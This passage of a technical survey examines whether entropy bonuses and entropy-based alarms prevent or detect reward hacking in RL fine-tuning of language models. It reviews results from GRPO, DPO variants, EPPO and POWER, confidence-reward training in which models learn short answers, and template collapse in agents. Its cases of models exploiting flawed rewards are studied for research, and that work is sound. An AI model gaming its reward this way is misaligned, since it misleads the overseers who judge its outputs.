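*Revisiting Entropy* compared these methods by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with a verifiable reward. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, both averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Final entropy | One answer | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
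| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Larger advantages for high-entropy tokens | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Random clipping | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |

Final entropy varies by a factor of 32 across runs, while single-answer accuracy stays within 2.5 points. The run with the lowest entropy has the highest accuracy. Higher entropy mostly helps when the model gets many attempts. Even then, making one update per batch with no entropy method does as well as KL-Cov.

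Random clipping, a useful control, drops the gradient for a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages, without using covariance. It matched Clip-Cov on single answers with little more than a quarter of Clip-Cov's entropy, though Clip-Cov did better over 64 attempts. Some of these methods' benefit may come from weakening the updates, regardless of which tokens they select.

Cui and colleagues' own results are more favourable. The verl *Recipe* for their method reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. But Clip-Cov doesn't guarantee stability. In one 7-billion-parameter run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% in 400 steps, as responses grew to the length limit. By then, nearly every answer was failing, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn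 from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to select.

### A separate entropy coefficient in DPO

Two papers split the KL penalty into its entropy and reference-model terms, give each its own weight, and train on preference pairs. With $\tau$ as the relative weight of the entropy term, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \tau\beta\,H(\pi;x) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)],$$

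and $\tau = 1$ gives ordinary RLHF. The optimum is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\Big)^{1/\tau}.$$

This is the ordinary optimal policy sampled at temperature $\tau$, with the temperature applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. The next table shows the results for the earlier example of the flattering exploit, at $\beta = 0.5$.

| $\tau$ | Usual answer | Exploit | Each other answer | Entropy |
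|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 52% | 1% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 43% | 45% | 6% | 1.06 |
| 2 | 36% | 37% | 14% | 1.28 |

Changing the entropy coefficient $\tau$ spreads or concentrates the probabilities but never changes their order. A higher $\tau$ can make the exploit less likely, but the exploit remains the most likely answer in every row. Changing the order takes a better reward or a stronger pull towards the reference model. For example, raising $\beta$ to 0.66 makes the usual answer the most likely again, as in the earlier table.

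In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024) reduced the entropy weight. The loss for their method, H-DPO, differs from DPO's only in multiplying the policy's log-ratio by $\tau\beta$ instead of $\beta$. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with three random seeds and tested it on mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and instruction following (IFEval).

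| $\tau$ | Entropy | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 |
| 0.95 | 1.22 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 |

At $\tau = 0.9$, the policy has 16% less entropy than the DPO policy and scores higher on all four tests. The gains are small, and the one on GSM8K is about the size of the variation between seeds. Still, they count against the premise that improvement without reward hacking leaves entropy mostly intact. An entropy weight above 1 helped only on coding, when the model had more than 100 attempts at each problem.

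In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) increased the entropy weight to preserve minority views. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another and the reference model has no preference between them, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ raises the four-to-one ratio to the tenth power, or about a million to one. Setting the entropy weight, $\tau\beta$, to 1 would restore the four-to-one ratio.

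Slocum and colleagues got the best results from intermediate entropy weights. Mistral-7B models trained this way gave more varied answers at a given quality than DPO models sampled at a higher temperature, but very large weights lowered quality. On hard GSM8K problems with 128 attempts, the method beat DPO by 10%, while plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The higher-entropy models were also less overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the preference data may be why full proportionality works badly. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the chat dataset, much of it probably by chance, and exaggerating the majority's preference filters out some of that noise.

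These two sets of results are compatible, since a narrow policy does better with one attempt and a varied policy does better with many. But the entropy coefficient also changes how far the policy moves from its starting point. When two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the reference term in the loss is zero, and training with $\tau = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$ is identical to ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.2$. Slocum and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1, so some of the benefit they attribute to entropy could come from the policy staying closer to its starting point. Both papers evaluate finished models and don't track proxy reward and true quality during training, so they don't show whether either setting delays over-optimisation.

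### Energy loss as a substitute for entropy

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, tested a regulariser against reward hacking directly. It acts on the network's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its entries, written $\|h\|_1$, and the energy loss of a layer as

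$$\Delta E(x) = \|h^{\text{in}}(x)\|_1 - \|h^{\text{out}}(x)\|_1,$$

averaged over the tokens of the response. If a state of $(3, -2, 1)$ enters a layer and $(1, -1, 0.5)$ leaves it, the energy loss is $6 - 2.5 = 3.5$.

In four models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, energy loss in the final layer rose steadily during PPO. It rose most for responses that GPT-4 classified as hacks, because they were off topic, repetitive or needlessly cautious. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's classification in 97.5% of a sample of 200 chat responses. Miao and colleagues' algorithm, EPPO, therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward:

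$$\hat r(y \mid x) = r(y \mid x) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E^{\text{start}}(x) - \Delta E^{\text{policy}}(x)\big|,$$

where $\Delta E^{\text{start}}$ is the final-layer energy loss of the starting model.

GPT-4 then compared EPPO's answers with those of other methods. Each cell below gives the percentages of comparisons that EPPO won and lost with Llama3-8B, and the rest were ties. The first three columns are chat datasets and the last is Reddit summarisation.

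| Opponent | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72 / 9 | 69 / 11 | 62 / 14 | 81 / 9 |
| PPO | 76 / 7 | 78 / 10 | 68 / 12 | 66 / 13 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 59 / 11 | 46 / 21 | 51 / 20 | 57 / 18 |
| PPO with length penalty | 69 / 9 | 52 / 18 | 58 / 16 | 46 / 22 |
| PPO with InfoRM | 40 / 21 | 48 / 20 | 39 / 25 | 38 / 25 |

InfoRM is a reward model that filters out information irrelevant to preferences. Plain PPO's win rate fell sharply late in training, but EPPO's did not. The comparison with the KL penalty is reasonably fair, because the researchers tried five KL weights and EPPO beat all of them. Two human annotators also preferred EPPO to the KL-penalised policy on AlpacaFarm, by 49% to 19%. The weakest result was with Mistral-7B on harmlessness, where EPPO won 36% of comparisons with the KL-penalised policy and lost 34%.

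Miao and colleagues interpret EPPO as a form of entropy regularisation. Their argument starts from a bound on the mutual information between prompts $X$ and responses $Y$, which measures how much a response depends on its prompt:

$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E(X) + c)^2\big] + \ln\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}, \qquad c = \mathbb{E}\|h^{\text{out}}\|_1 - \mathbb{E}\|h^{\text{in}}\|_1 .$$

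Mutual information equals $H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* sets $H(Y \mid X)$ to zero, on the grounds that the prompt determines the response, and concludes that the bound on mutual information also holds for the output entropy $H(Y)$. As long as energy loss is below $-c$, lowering it raises the bound, so the paper infers that EPPO keeps entropy from dropping too far.

The argument fails because $H(Y \mid X)$ is the policy entropy. Setting it to zero assumes a deterministic policy, but the researchers sampled responses at a temperature of 0.8. The remaining term, $H(Y)$, measures how much answers vary from one prompt to another. For example, if a policy always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and a different answer to each of 1,000 equally common prompts, its $H(Y)$ is 6.9 nats and its policy entropy is zero.

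The bound also doesn't depend on the level of energy loss. Since $c$ is defined as minus the average energy loss, the expectation in the formula is the variance of energy loss across prompts. If every response lost 100 more units of energy, the bound would stay the same. Raising an upper bound also doesn't raise the quantity it limits. Finally, the proof of the bound in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* wrongly assumes that a probability density can't exceed 1.

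Miao and colleagues observe that energy loss rises largely because the final hidden state shrinks. Logits are a linear function of that state, so shrinking it without changing its direction would flatten the next-token distribution, raising entropy rather than lowering it. In models that rescale the state before computing logits, such as Llama, its size may have no direct effect on entropy.

EPPO's results are good evidence that penalising energy loss reduces hacking, but not that entropy is the reason. The penalty grows as energy loss moves away from the starting model's value in either direction, so it limits drift like a KL penalty, but only in a single internal number. Researchers could test whether energy loss is special by penalising drift in some other internal number and checking whether hacking falls as much.

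### Weighted entropy and pessimistic rewards

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, trace reward hacking to chance in the preference data. If one answer's true reward is a point lower than another's and the dataset compares them only once, the Bradley-Terry model gives a 27% chance that the label favours the worse answer. In what the paper calls Type I reward hacking, a rarely compared bad answer wins by luck and training makes the model more likely to produce it. In Type II, a rarely compared good answer loses by luck, and training suppresses something the starting model did well.

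They prove that DPO, IPO and SimPO are vulnerable to both. In one problem with three possible answers and true rewards between 0 and 1, each method has at least about a 10% chance of producing a policy whose true reward is more than 0.15 below the best policy's, however many comparisons the dataset contains. Keeping the policy close to the starting model does not prevent this.

Their remedy, POWER, uses weighted entropy:

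$$H_w(p) = -\sum_y w(y)\,p(y)\ln p(y).$$

With every weight equal to 1, this is ordinary entropy. Rashidinejad and Tian set $w(y)$ to $1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the response's length, so that long responses don't earn more just for having more tokens. The policy then maximises reward plus weighted entropy under a pessimistic reward, one that makes the policy look as bad as possible while still fitting the comparisons. This two-sided problem reduces to maximising the average of

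$$\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\ln\pi(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\ln\pi(y_l)}{|y_l|} + \frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right]\right) + \eta\beta\,\frac{\ln\pi(y_w)}{|y_w|}.$$

The part inside $\sigma$ closely resembles SimPO. The last term, weighted by $\eta$, makes the preferred responses more likely, as ordinary supervised training would.

The supervised term provides the protection. Çağatan and Akgün later showed that SimPO can also be derived from an entropy-regularised objective, but SimPO fails in the Type I example. POWER succeeds there with any positive entropy weight $\beta$, provided that $\eta$ exceeds roughly $4.7/(N - 4.7)$ for $N$ comparisons, which is about 0.05 when $N$ is 100. Entropy instead makes it possible to reduce the two-sided problem to a single loss, and it keeps the performance guarantee from weakening as the best policy gets further from the starting model.

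POWER still fails in the Type II example, so Rashidinejad and Tian add dynamic labels, a technique that doesn't involve entropy. It gradually moves each preference label towards the value at which its gradient is zero. The policy learns from frequently compared pairs before their labels have moved far, but on rare pairs the gradient fades first, so the policy keeps its original preference.

The combined method, POWER-DL, outperformed DPO and SimPO with Llama-3-8B in four settings, when trained on about 7,000 or 61,000 comparisons. Its largest gains over DPO were 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use automated judges. It also kept or improved the model's mathematics scores, which sometimes dropped substantially under DPO and SimPO. Adding a supervised term to DPO lowered the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 22.5% to 19.1% in one setting and raised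 it from 44.2% to 46.0% in another. POWER-DL changes the length normalisation, the margin, the supervised term and the labels together, so its benchmark gains can't be attributed to weighted entropy. SimPO over-optimised in Çağatan and Akgün's offline runs the following year, which suggests that rewarding entropy is not enough by itself to prevent over-optimisation.

### What an entropy term protects against

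The usual argument for entropy terms is that they encourage exploration, but whether exploration helps depends on the reward. A policy that keeps trying unlikely responses will find more of whatever scores well. High-scoring responses are mostly correct if the reward is verifiable, but with a flawed reward model they also include exploits that a narrower policy would never have sampled.

Robustness to errors in the reward is a stronger argument in RLHF. Rashidinejad and Tian cite work by Eysenbach and Levine (2022) that connects maximum-entropy training with robust reinforcement learning. The connection follows from an identity that holds for any policy:

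$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \alpha H(\pi) = \min_{r'}\left\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r'] + \alpha \ln \sum_y e^{(r(y) - r'(y))/\alpha}\right\}.$$

Maximising reward plus entropy is the same as maximising the worst case over alternative rewards $r'$, where a penalty limits how far $r'$ can fall below $r$. The worst alternative cuts the reward most for the responses the policy gives most often, so a policy that spreads its probability over more responses loses less reward.

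A KL penalty provides the same kind of insurance, with each response in the sum weighted by its probability under the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \min_{r'}\left\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r'] + \beta \ln \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y) - r'(y))/\beta}\right\}.$$

This weighting makes it easy for $r'$ to lower the reward for text that the reference model would rarely write, so high scores on such text have less influence on the policy. Gao and colleagues attributed most over-optimisation to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and those answers will often be improbable under the reference model too. A pure entropy term lacks this weighting. It discourages the policy from relying too heavily on a few responses, but it does not reduce the influence of high scores on unfamiliar text, where a reward model is most likely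 to be wrong.

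## Training runs in which entropy misleads

Even if rewarding entropy does little to prevent hacking, logging it could still reveal hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that high entropy goes with random, unhelpful responses and low entropy with repetitive, reward-hacked ones. It recommends logging response entropy, the share of unique $n$-grams and the spread of rewards, and treats a simultaneous drop in all three as a sign of collapse.

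The rule works only if entropy usually stays up in healthy runs and usually falls in bad ones. Researchers have documented exceptions of both kinds, mostly in training with rewards other than human preferences.

### Falling entropy while accuracy rises

The broadest evidence that healthy runs lose entropy comes from Cui and colleagues. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable rewards, using no entropy bonus and, by default, no KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept declining towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 steps, and more than 90% of each had occurred by step 800.

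A curve with two constants fits these runs closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy and $H$ is policy entropy. Since $e^H$ is the policy's perplexity, accuracy rises in a straight line as perplexity falls. Suppose $a$ is 20 percentage points and $b$ is 70. At an entropy of 0.69 nats, perplexity is 2 and accuracy is 30%. At zero entropy, perplexity is 1 and accuracy reaches its ceiling of 50%. An alarm set to go off when entropy has halved would stop this run at 42%, with 8 points still to gain.

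Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the curve stayed the same across the algorithms they tested, including RLOO, which is also used in RLHF.

None of this applies directly to training against a learned reward. On this curve, accuracy can only rise as entropy falls, but true quality eventually declines in an over-optimised run. If entropy falls throughout such a run, quality must leave the curve at some point. That departure would be of little use as a warning, because detecting it requires measuring true quality, which would reveal the problem anyway. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relationship may not be universal, since studies with other models or with data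 from other policies found different entropy patterns.

The curve describes runs that don't manipulate entropy, and the relationship doesn't hold when researchers compare methods that do. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found that Clip-Cov had the highest average score across five benchmarks at 3 billion parameters, and KL-Cov had the highest at 7 billion. Ranking the methods by score didn't give the same order as ranking them by entropy at either size.

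*What Broke & Why* reports similar experience with task-trained agents. In some of its runs, low entropy came with useful sharpening of the policy. In another, entropy stayed high while accuracy zigzagged. It recommends reading entropy together with validation results. This is easy when a program can check the answers. In RLHF, validation means judging true quality, and an entropy alarm is appealing because it might reduce the need for that.

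### Falling entropy under a random reward

Cui and colleagues' curve doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gains. Both quantities change quickly and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither affected the other.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a random reward in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Each response earned 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever its content, so all responses had the same expected reward and the policy had nothing to learn or exploit. The experiments covered Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

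Since these rewards are unrelated to the policy's probabilities, the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy, but entropy fell when training used clipping. Chen and colleagues explain that the formula leaves out clipping and the higher-order effects of each update.

A simplified example shows how a limit on increases can lower entropy. Suppose a lucky coin toss would multiply a rare token's probability by 1.4, and an unlucky one would multiply it by 0.7. The average factor is 1.05. If clipping caps increases at 1.2, the average drops to 0.95, and the token tends to disappear over many updates. The cap never affects tokens that are already very likely, so probability moves from rare tokens to common ones. Adding a floor of 0.8 on decreases would raise the rare token's average factor from 0.95 to 1.0. Real clipping is softer because it only removes a token's gradient after the token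 has passed the limit. But *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* also finds that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy.

Researchers have disagreed about the effect on accuracy. Shao and colleagues (2025) reported large gains on a mathematics benchmark when they trained Qwen-Math models on random rewards. Wu and colleagues (2025) suspected that these models had already seen the benchmark, so reinforcing their most likely responses brought out memorised answers. Chen and colleagues found similar gains in Llama and QwQ models, which suggests that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. They conclude that neither clipping nor the loss of entropy caused the gains, and that making a policy more deterministic isn't enough to improve it.

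This is a false positive for an entropy alarm, caused by the optimiser. It could also happen in RLHF, because PPO and GRPO clip their updates whatever the source of the reward. GRPO is particularly prone to it when the reward model can't distinguish between the answers in a group. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a difference of 0.01 points that is only noise can produce advantages as large as a difference of a full point.

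### When the model's confidence is the reward

Falling entropy accompanies reward hacking in one kind of training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model only for low average token entropy in its responses, without checking whether the answers are correct, and reports that reasoning improves.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* that such gains don't last in programming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with four rewards based on its own confidence, and compared these with GRPO on real test cases.

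| | Early in training | Confidence rewards, step 100 | GRPO with test cases, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Sampled entropy per token | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

The run rewarded for low token entropy reached 16.6% on a coding benchmark at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that GRPO reached at step 100. The low-entropy run then stopped improving. A run with a different confidence reward fell to 9.3% by step 200. The models had learned to give short answers, which earn higher confidence scores, even on problems that need long reasoning.

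This is reward hacking, since confidence kept rising after accuracy had peaked. But the proxy reward was low entropy itself or a closely related measure, so watching entropy fall was the same as watching the reward rise. The reward favoured lower entropy from the first step, including the 30 steps in which accuracy improved. An entropy threshold would have needed calibration against measured accuracy to separate those steps from the later hacking.

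Jin and colleagues' GRPO run is better evidence for the hypothesis, because accuracy improved with little loss of entropy. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, most of the entropy was gone after 200 steps. The difference may be due to the starting models, since Jin and colleagues used one that had already trained on 800,000 reasoning samples, while Cui and colleagues used base models. If so, the amount of entropy lost in a run without reward hacking depends on earlier training, and a threshold set using one starting model could give false alarms on another.

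### The ordinary loss of variety after RLHF

RLHF often narrows a model's outputs without any obvious exploit. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low output entropy as a general characteristic of RLHF-trained models. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Kirk and colleagues (2024), among others, for the finding that alignment concentrates probability on a narrow set of preferred responses and makes outputs less varied in meaning.

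The optimisation itself explains part of this, because a small KL weight exaggerates small differences in reward. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) identify another cause in the preference data, which they call typicality bias. Annotators systematically favour familiar text, in line with well-established findings in cognitive psychology, and the paper confirmed this bias in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding as a tendency for annotators to prefer the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct.

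The formula for the optimal policy shows how strongly a slight bias can affect entropy. Let $q(x,y)$ be the part of the reward that reflects quality, and let the bias add a multiple of the reference model's log-probability:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Substituting this into the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

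The earlier reference model gives 70% to its usual answer and 10% to each of three others. If all four answers are equally good and $\alpha = 0.1$, the usual answer scores about 0.19 points more than the others, so annotators choose it over any one of them 55% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 2, so the usual answer rises to 94%, the others drop to about 2% each, and entropy falls by 70%, from 0.94 to 0.28 nats. This drop comes from a small preference among equally good answers, whereas a harmful exploit at first raised entropy in the earlier example with the same reference model.

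Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the bias, because it comes from the annotators' preferences. The reward model correctly predicts which answers they choose, and even a perfect estimate of their preferences would include the bias.

When a policy's answers become less varied but each is as good as before, whether this counts as reward hacking depends on whether true quality includes variety. A judge who compares individual answers would find no decline, but someone who asks for ten story ideas and gets ten versions of the same one would. An entropy alarm would detect the loss of variety, but it couldn't distinguish it from a policy settling on bad answers.

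The lost variety is also partly recoverable without further training. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke, then draws one from the list. The policy can have low entropy on the ordinary prompt and still give varied answers to the reworded one, which suggests that it can still produce the alternatives. Measured entropy therefore depends partly on the wording of the probe prompts.

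If a policy starts RLHF with too much variety, some loss of entropy is a correction that brings it closer to how people write. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models are more varied than the text they are supposed to match, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring models closer to that text whether they start with too much variety or too little.

Narrowing has one drawback that standard quality scores can miss, which is worse calibration. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, pretrained models are often well calibrated, meaning that answers they give a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time, but RLHF can destroy this calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that, in training with verifiable rewards, runs whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated. Low entropy may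 therefore be a better warning of overconfidence than of hacking.

### One template for every prompt

Training can also fail without setting off an alarm on falling entropy. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe such a failure in agents, which are language models that act over several turns. The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, navigation on a slippery grid, mathematics and online shopping, and the reward came from the task itself. Most experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO or a variant of GRPO.

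The agents write out their reasoning before they act. Over training, this reasoning became generic. An agent could still produce many different texts for the same puzzle, but it drew them from the same stock of phrases for every puzzle. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. It is not reward hacking, because the templates don't earn extra reward from the environment.

Policy entropy misses template collapse because it measures variety within each prompt. With $X$ for the prompt and $Z$ for the reasoning, the earlier identity for mutual information reads

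$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

Template collapse reduces the mutual information between prompts and responses, $I(X;Z)$, but can leave policy entropy unchanged. For example, with 64 equally common prompts, one policy might have eight phrasings of its own for each prompt, while another uses the same eight templates for all of them. The two policies can have the same entropy, although the second has lower mutual information.

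| | Eight phrasings per prompt | Eight shared templates |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Mutual information | 4.16 | 0 |
| Chance of identifying the prompt from the reasoning | 100% | 1.6% |

To estimate mutual information during training, Wang and colleagues take each sampled piece of reasoning and calculate its likelihood under its own prompt and under the other prompts in the batch. With $P$ prompts, and $L_j$ for the log-likelihood of the reasoning under prompt $j$, the estimate for reasoning $z$ written for prompt $i$ is

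$$\frac{1}{|z|}\left(L_i - \ln \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} e^{L_j}\right).$$

The value is zero when the reasoning is equally likely under all $P$ prompts, and reaches a maximum of about $\ln P$ divided by the number of tokens $|z|$ when it is likely only under its own prompt. Because that maximum depends on length, raw values from runs with short and long reasoning aren't directly comparable. A simpler version, retrieval accuracy, is how often a piece of reasoning is most likely under its own prompt. Neither version needs new samples or a second model, but each piece of reasoning has to be scored under all $P$ prompts.

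In the run that Wang and colleagues plot, retrieval accuracy dropped well before task success did. They describe entropy as stable in their abstract, but in this run it spiked while retrieval accuracy was falling. An alarm for falling entropy would have missed the problem whether entropy was stable or spiking. An alarm for sudden rises might have caught this run, so the claim that entropy can't reveal template collapse is too strong.

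Wang and colleagues also compared runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filtering rules. Across these runs, the best measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures ranged from −0.14 to −0.11. They interpret the negative sign as evidence that entropy points in the wrong direction, but correlations that small more plausibly indicate little or no relationship. The +0.39 is also modest, and part of it may reflect the choice of runs, because the filtering rule raised both mutual information and success.

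Wang and colleagues based that filtering rule on their explanation of the collapse. When all the attempts at a puzzle earn nearly the same reward, the advantages are close to zero and the task provides little gradient. The entropy bonus and KL penalty act on every prompt with about the same strength, so they dominate those updates. The researchers confirmed this by measuring gradients for prompts grouped by how much their rewards varied. Training only on prompts with varied rewards raised the standard PPO agent's peak success on the box-pushing puzzle from 12.9% to 28.9%. In a separate test, agents trained only on the prompts with the least varied rewards had the lowest success and mutual information.

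The explanation fits the entropy bonus better than the KL penalty. An entropy bonus rewards variety whether or not it suits the prompt, so it can keep policy entropy high while the reasoning turns generic. A KL penalty pulls the policy towards what the reference model would write for the same prompt, which should help keep the reasoning specific to that prompt. The gradient measurements show how strong the two terms are, but they don't show that both erase differences between prompts.

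A similar failure could occur in RLHF as genuine reward hacking. If a reward model overrates warm, agreeable replies, a policy could learn many such replies and draw from them for every question. Policy entropy could stay high even as the replies depended less and less on what the user asked. Nobody has tested whether mutual information between questions and replies would detect this in RLHF.

### Constant entropy in image models

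Image generators provide a direct example from RLHF, with an unusually clean reason for the failure. A flow-matching model starts from random noise and turns it into an image over many small steps. For reinforcement learning, each step also adds a little fresh noise, so that the model produces varied samples to compare:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c) + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

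Here $c$ is the text prompt and $\mu_\theta$ is the network's choice of where to go next. The noise schedule fixes $\sigma_t$ in advance. For an image with $d$ dimensions, the entropy of the step is

$$H_t = \frac{d}{2}\Big(1 + \ln\big(2\pi\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t\big)\Big).$$

Because the network's parameters don't appear in this formula, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* that training can't change policy entropy. When they fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for these models, measured entropy stayed nearly constant while the images grew more alike. For example, different samples for the same portrait prompt looked very similar.

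A one-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Suppose half of all starting noise leads to a final step centred on −5 and the other half to one centred on +5, each with noise of variance 1. The final step has an entropy of 1.42 nats, and the outputs overall have about 2.11. If training moves both centres to +5, the entropy of the final step stays at 1.42 nats, but that of the outputs falls to 1.42. Adding up the entropy of every step doesn't help, because the total includes variation between paths that end at the same image.

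Tan and colleagues used two base models, with both neural reward models and rule-based rewards. They describe the outcome as higher quality at the expense of diversity, which does not demonstrate reward hacking.

Their replacement, perceptual entropy, measures spread in the features of an image-recognition network. At each step, it compares the features of the noisy sample with those of the noise-free centre:

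$$H_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\phi(x_{t-1}) - \phi(\mu)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}\right] + \text{constant},$$

where $\phi$ converts an intermediate image into features and $\mu$ is the centre under the policy that generated the samples. Since the constant doesn't depend on the model, this is really a rescaled variance of features. It also measures the effect of noise within one step, which is not quite the variety among finished images. Still, Tan and colleagues found that adding it to the reward gave a better balance of quality and diversity.

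They also fitted Cui and colleagues' curve with perceptual entropy in place of policy entropy. In this version, $R$ is a reward score that can come from a learned model, whereas Cui and colleagues used the share of correct answers. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the gains in $R$ are real.

Constant policy entropy is specific to models with a fixed noise schedule. A language model's parameters determine the whole distribution over next tokens, so training can change its entropy. The distinction between variety in raw outputs and variety in what people perceive still applies to language models. GX-Chen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in text, where wording became more varied while meaning became less varied.

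### Entropy surges in agent training

Entropy surged in the household and shopping agents that Li and colleagues trained on task rewards. These surges were an instability, not a reward hack. Reward often stalled or fell during them, whereas a successful hack would have raised it.

A surge begins when lowering the probability of bad attempts drags down similar good ones. For a group of $G$ attempts with advantages $A_j$, the average log-likelihood changes at a rate proportional to

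$$\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j c_j,$$

where $c_j$ measures how closely the gradient for attempt $j$ aligns with the gradients for the group as a whole. Suppose two good attempts have advantages of +1 and alignments of 0.2, and two bad ones have advantages of −1 and alignments of 0.5. The sum is $0.4 - 1.0 = -0.6$, so the group as a whole becomes less likely, even though the rewards are correct. Since these are the responses the policy usually gives, entropy rises. The policy then tries more varied actions, the attempts become easier to tell apart, and the correct ones recover. As the policy concentrates on them, the attempts become similar again, which sets up the next surge.

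To test this account, Li and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushes the network's representations of correct and incorrect attempts apart. The term improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the household tasks by 2.8%. A Llama model whose success rate had collapsed to zero under ordinary GRPO training reached 79.7% with it. These results support the explanation, although the term could also have helped by making the task easier to learn.

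Besides missing the surges, an alarm on falling entropy could go off while the agent is still learning the format for its actions, and again while correct responses are recovering. An alarm for sharp rises would work better here and would also suit the RLHF runs of Çağatan and Akgün, where entropy rose in the policies that over-optimised. But Li and colleagues found that damage such as repeated sentences and invented product details can persist after entropy has come back down, and accumulate from one cycle to the next.

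## Tests of entropy-based warning and stopping rules

The false alarms and missed failures described so far come from runs that researchers examined after the fact. To measure how often an alarm is right, researchers have to set the rule in advance and then test it on runs they didn't use to design it. Few have done this with entropy, and none of the tests below tracked policy entropy during training on human preferences.

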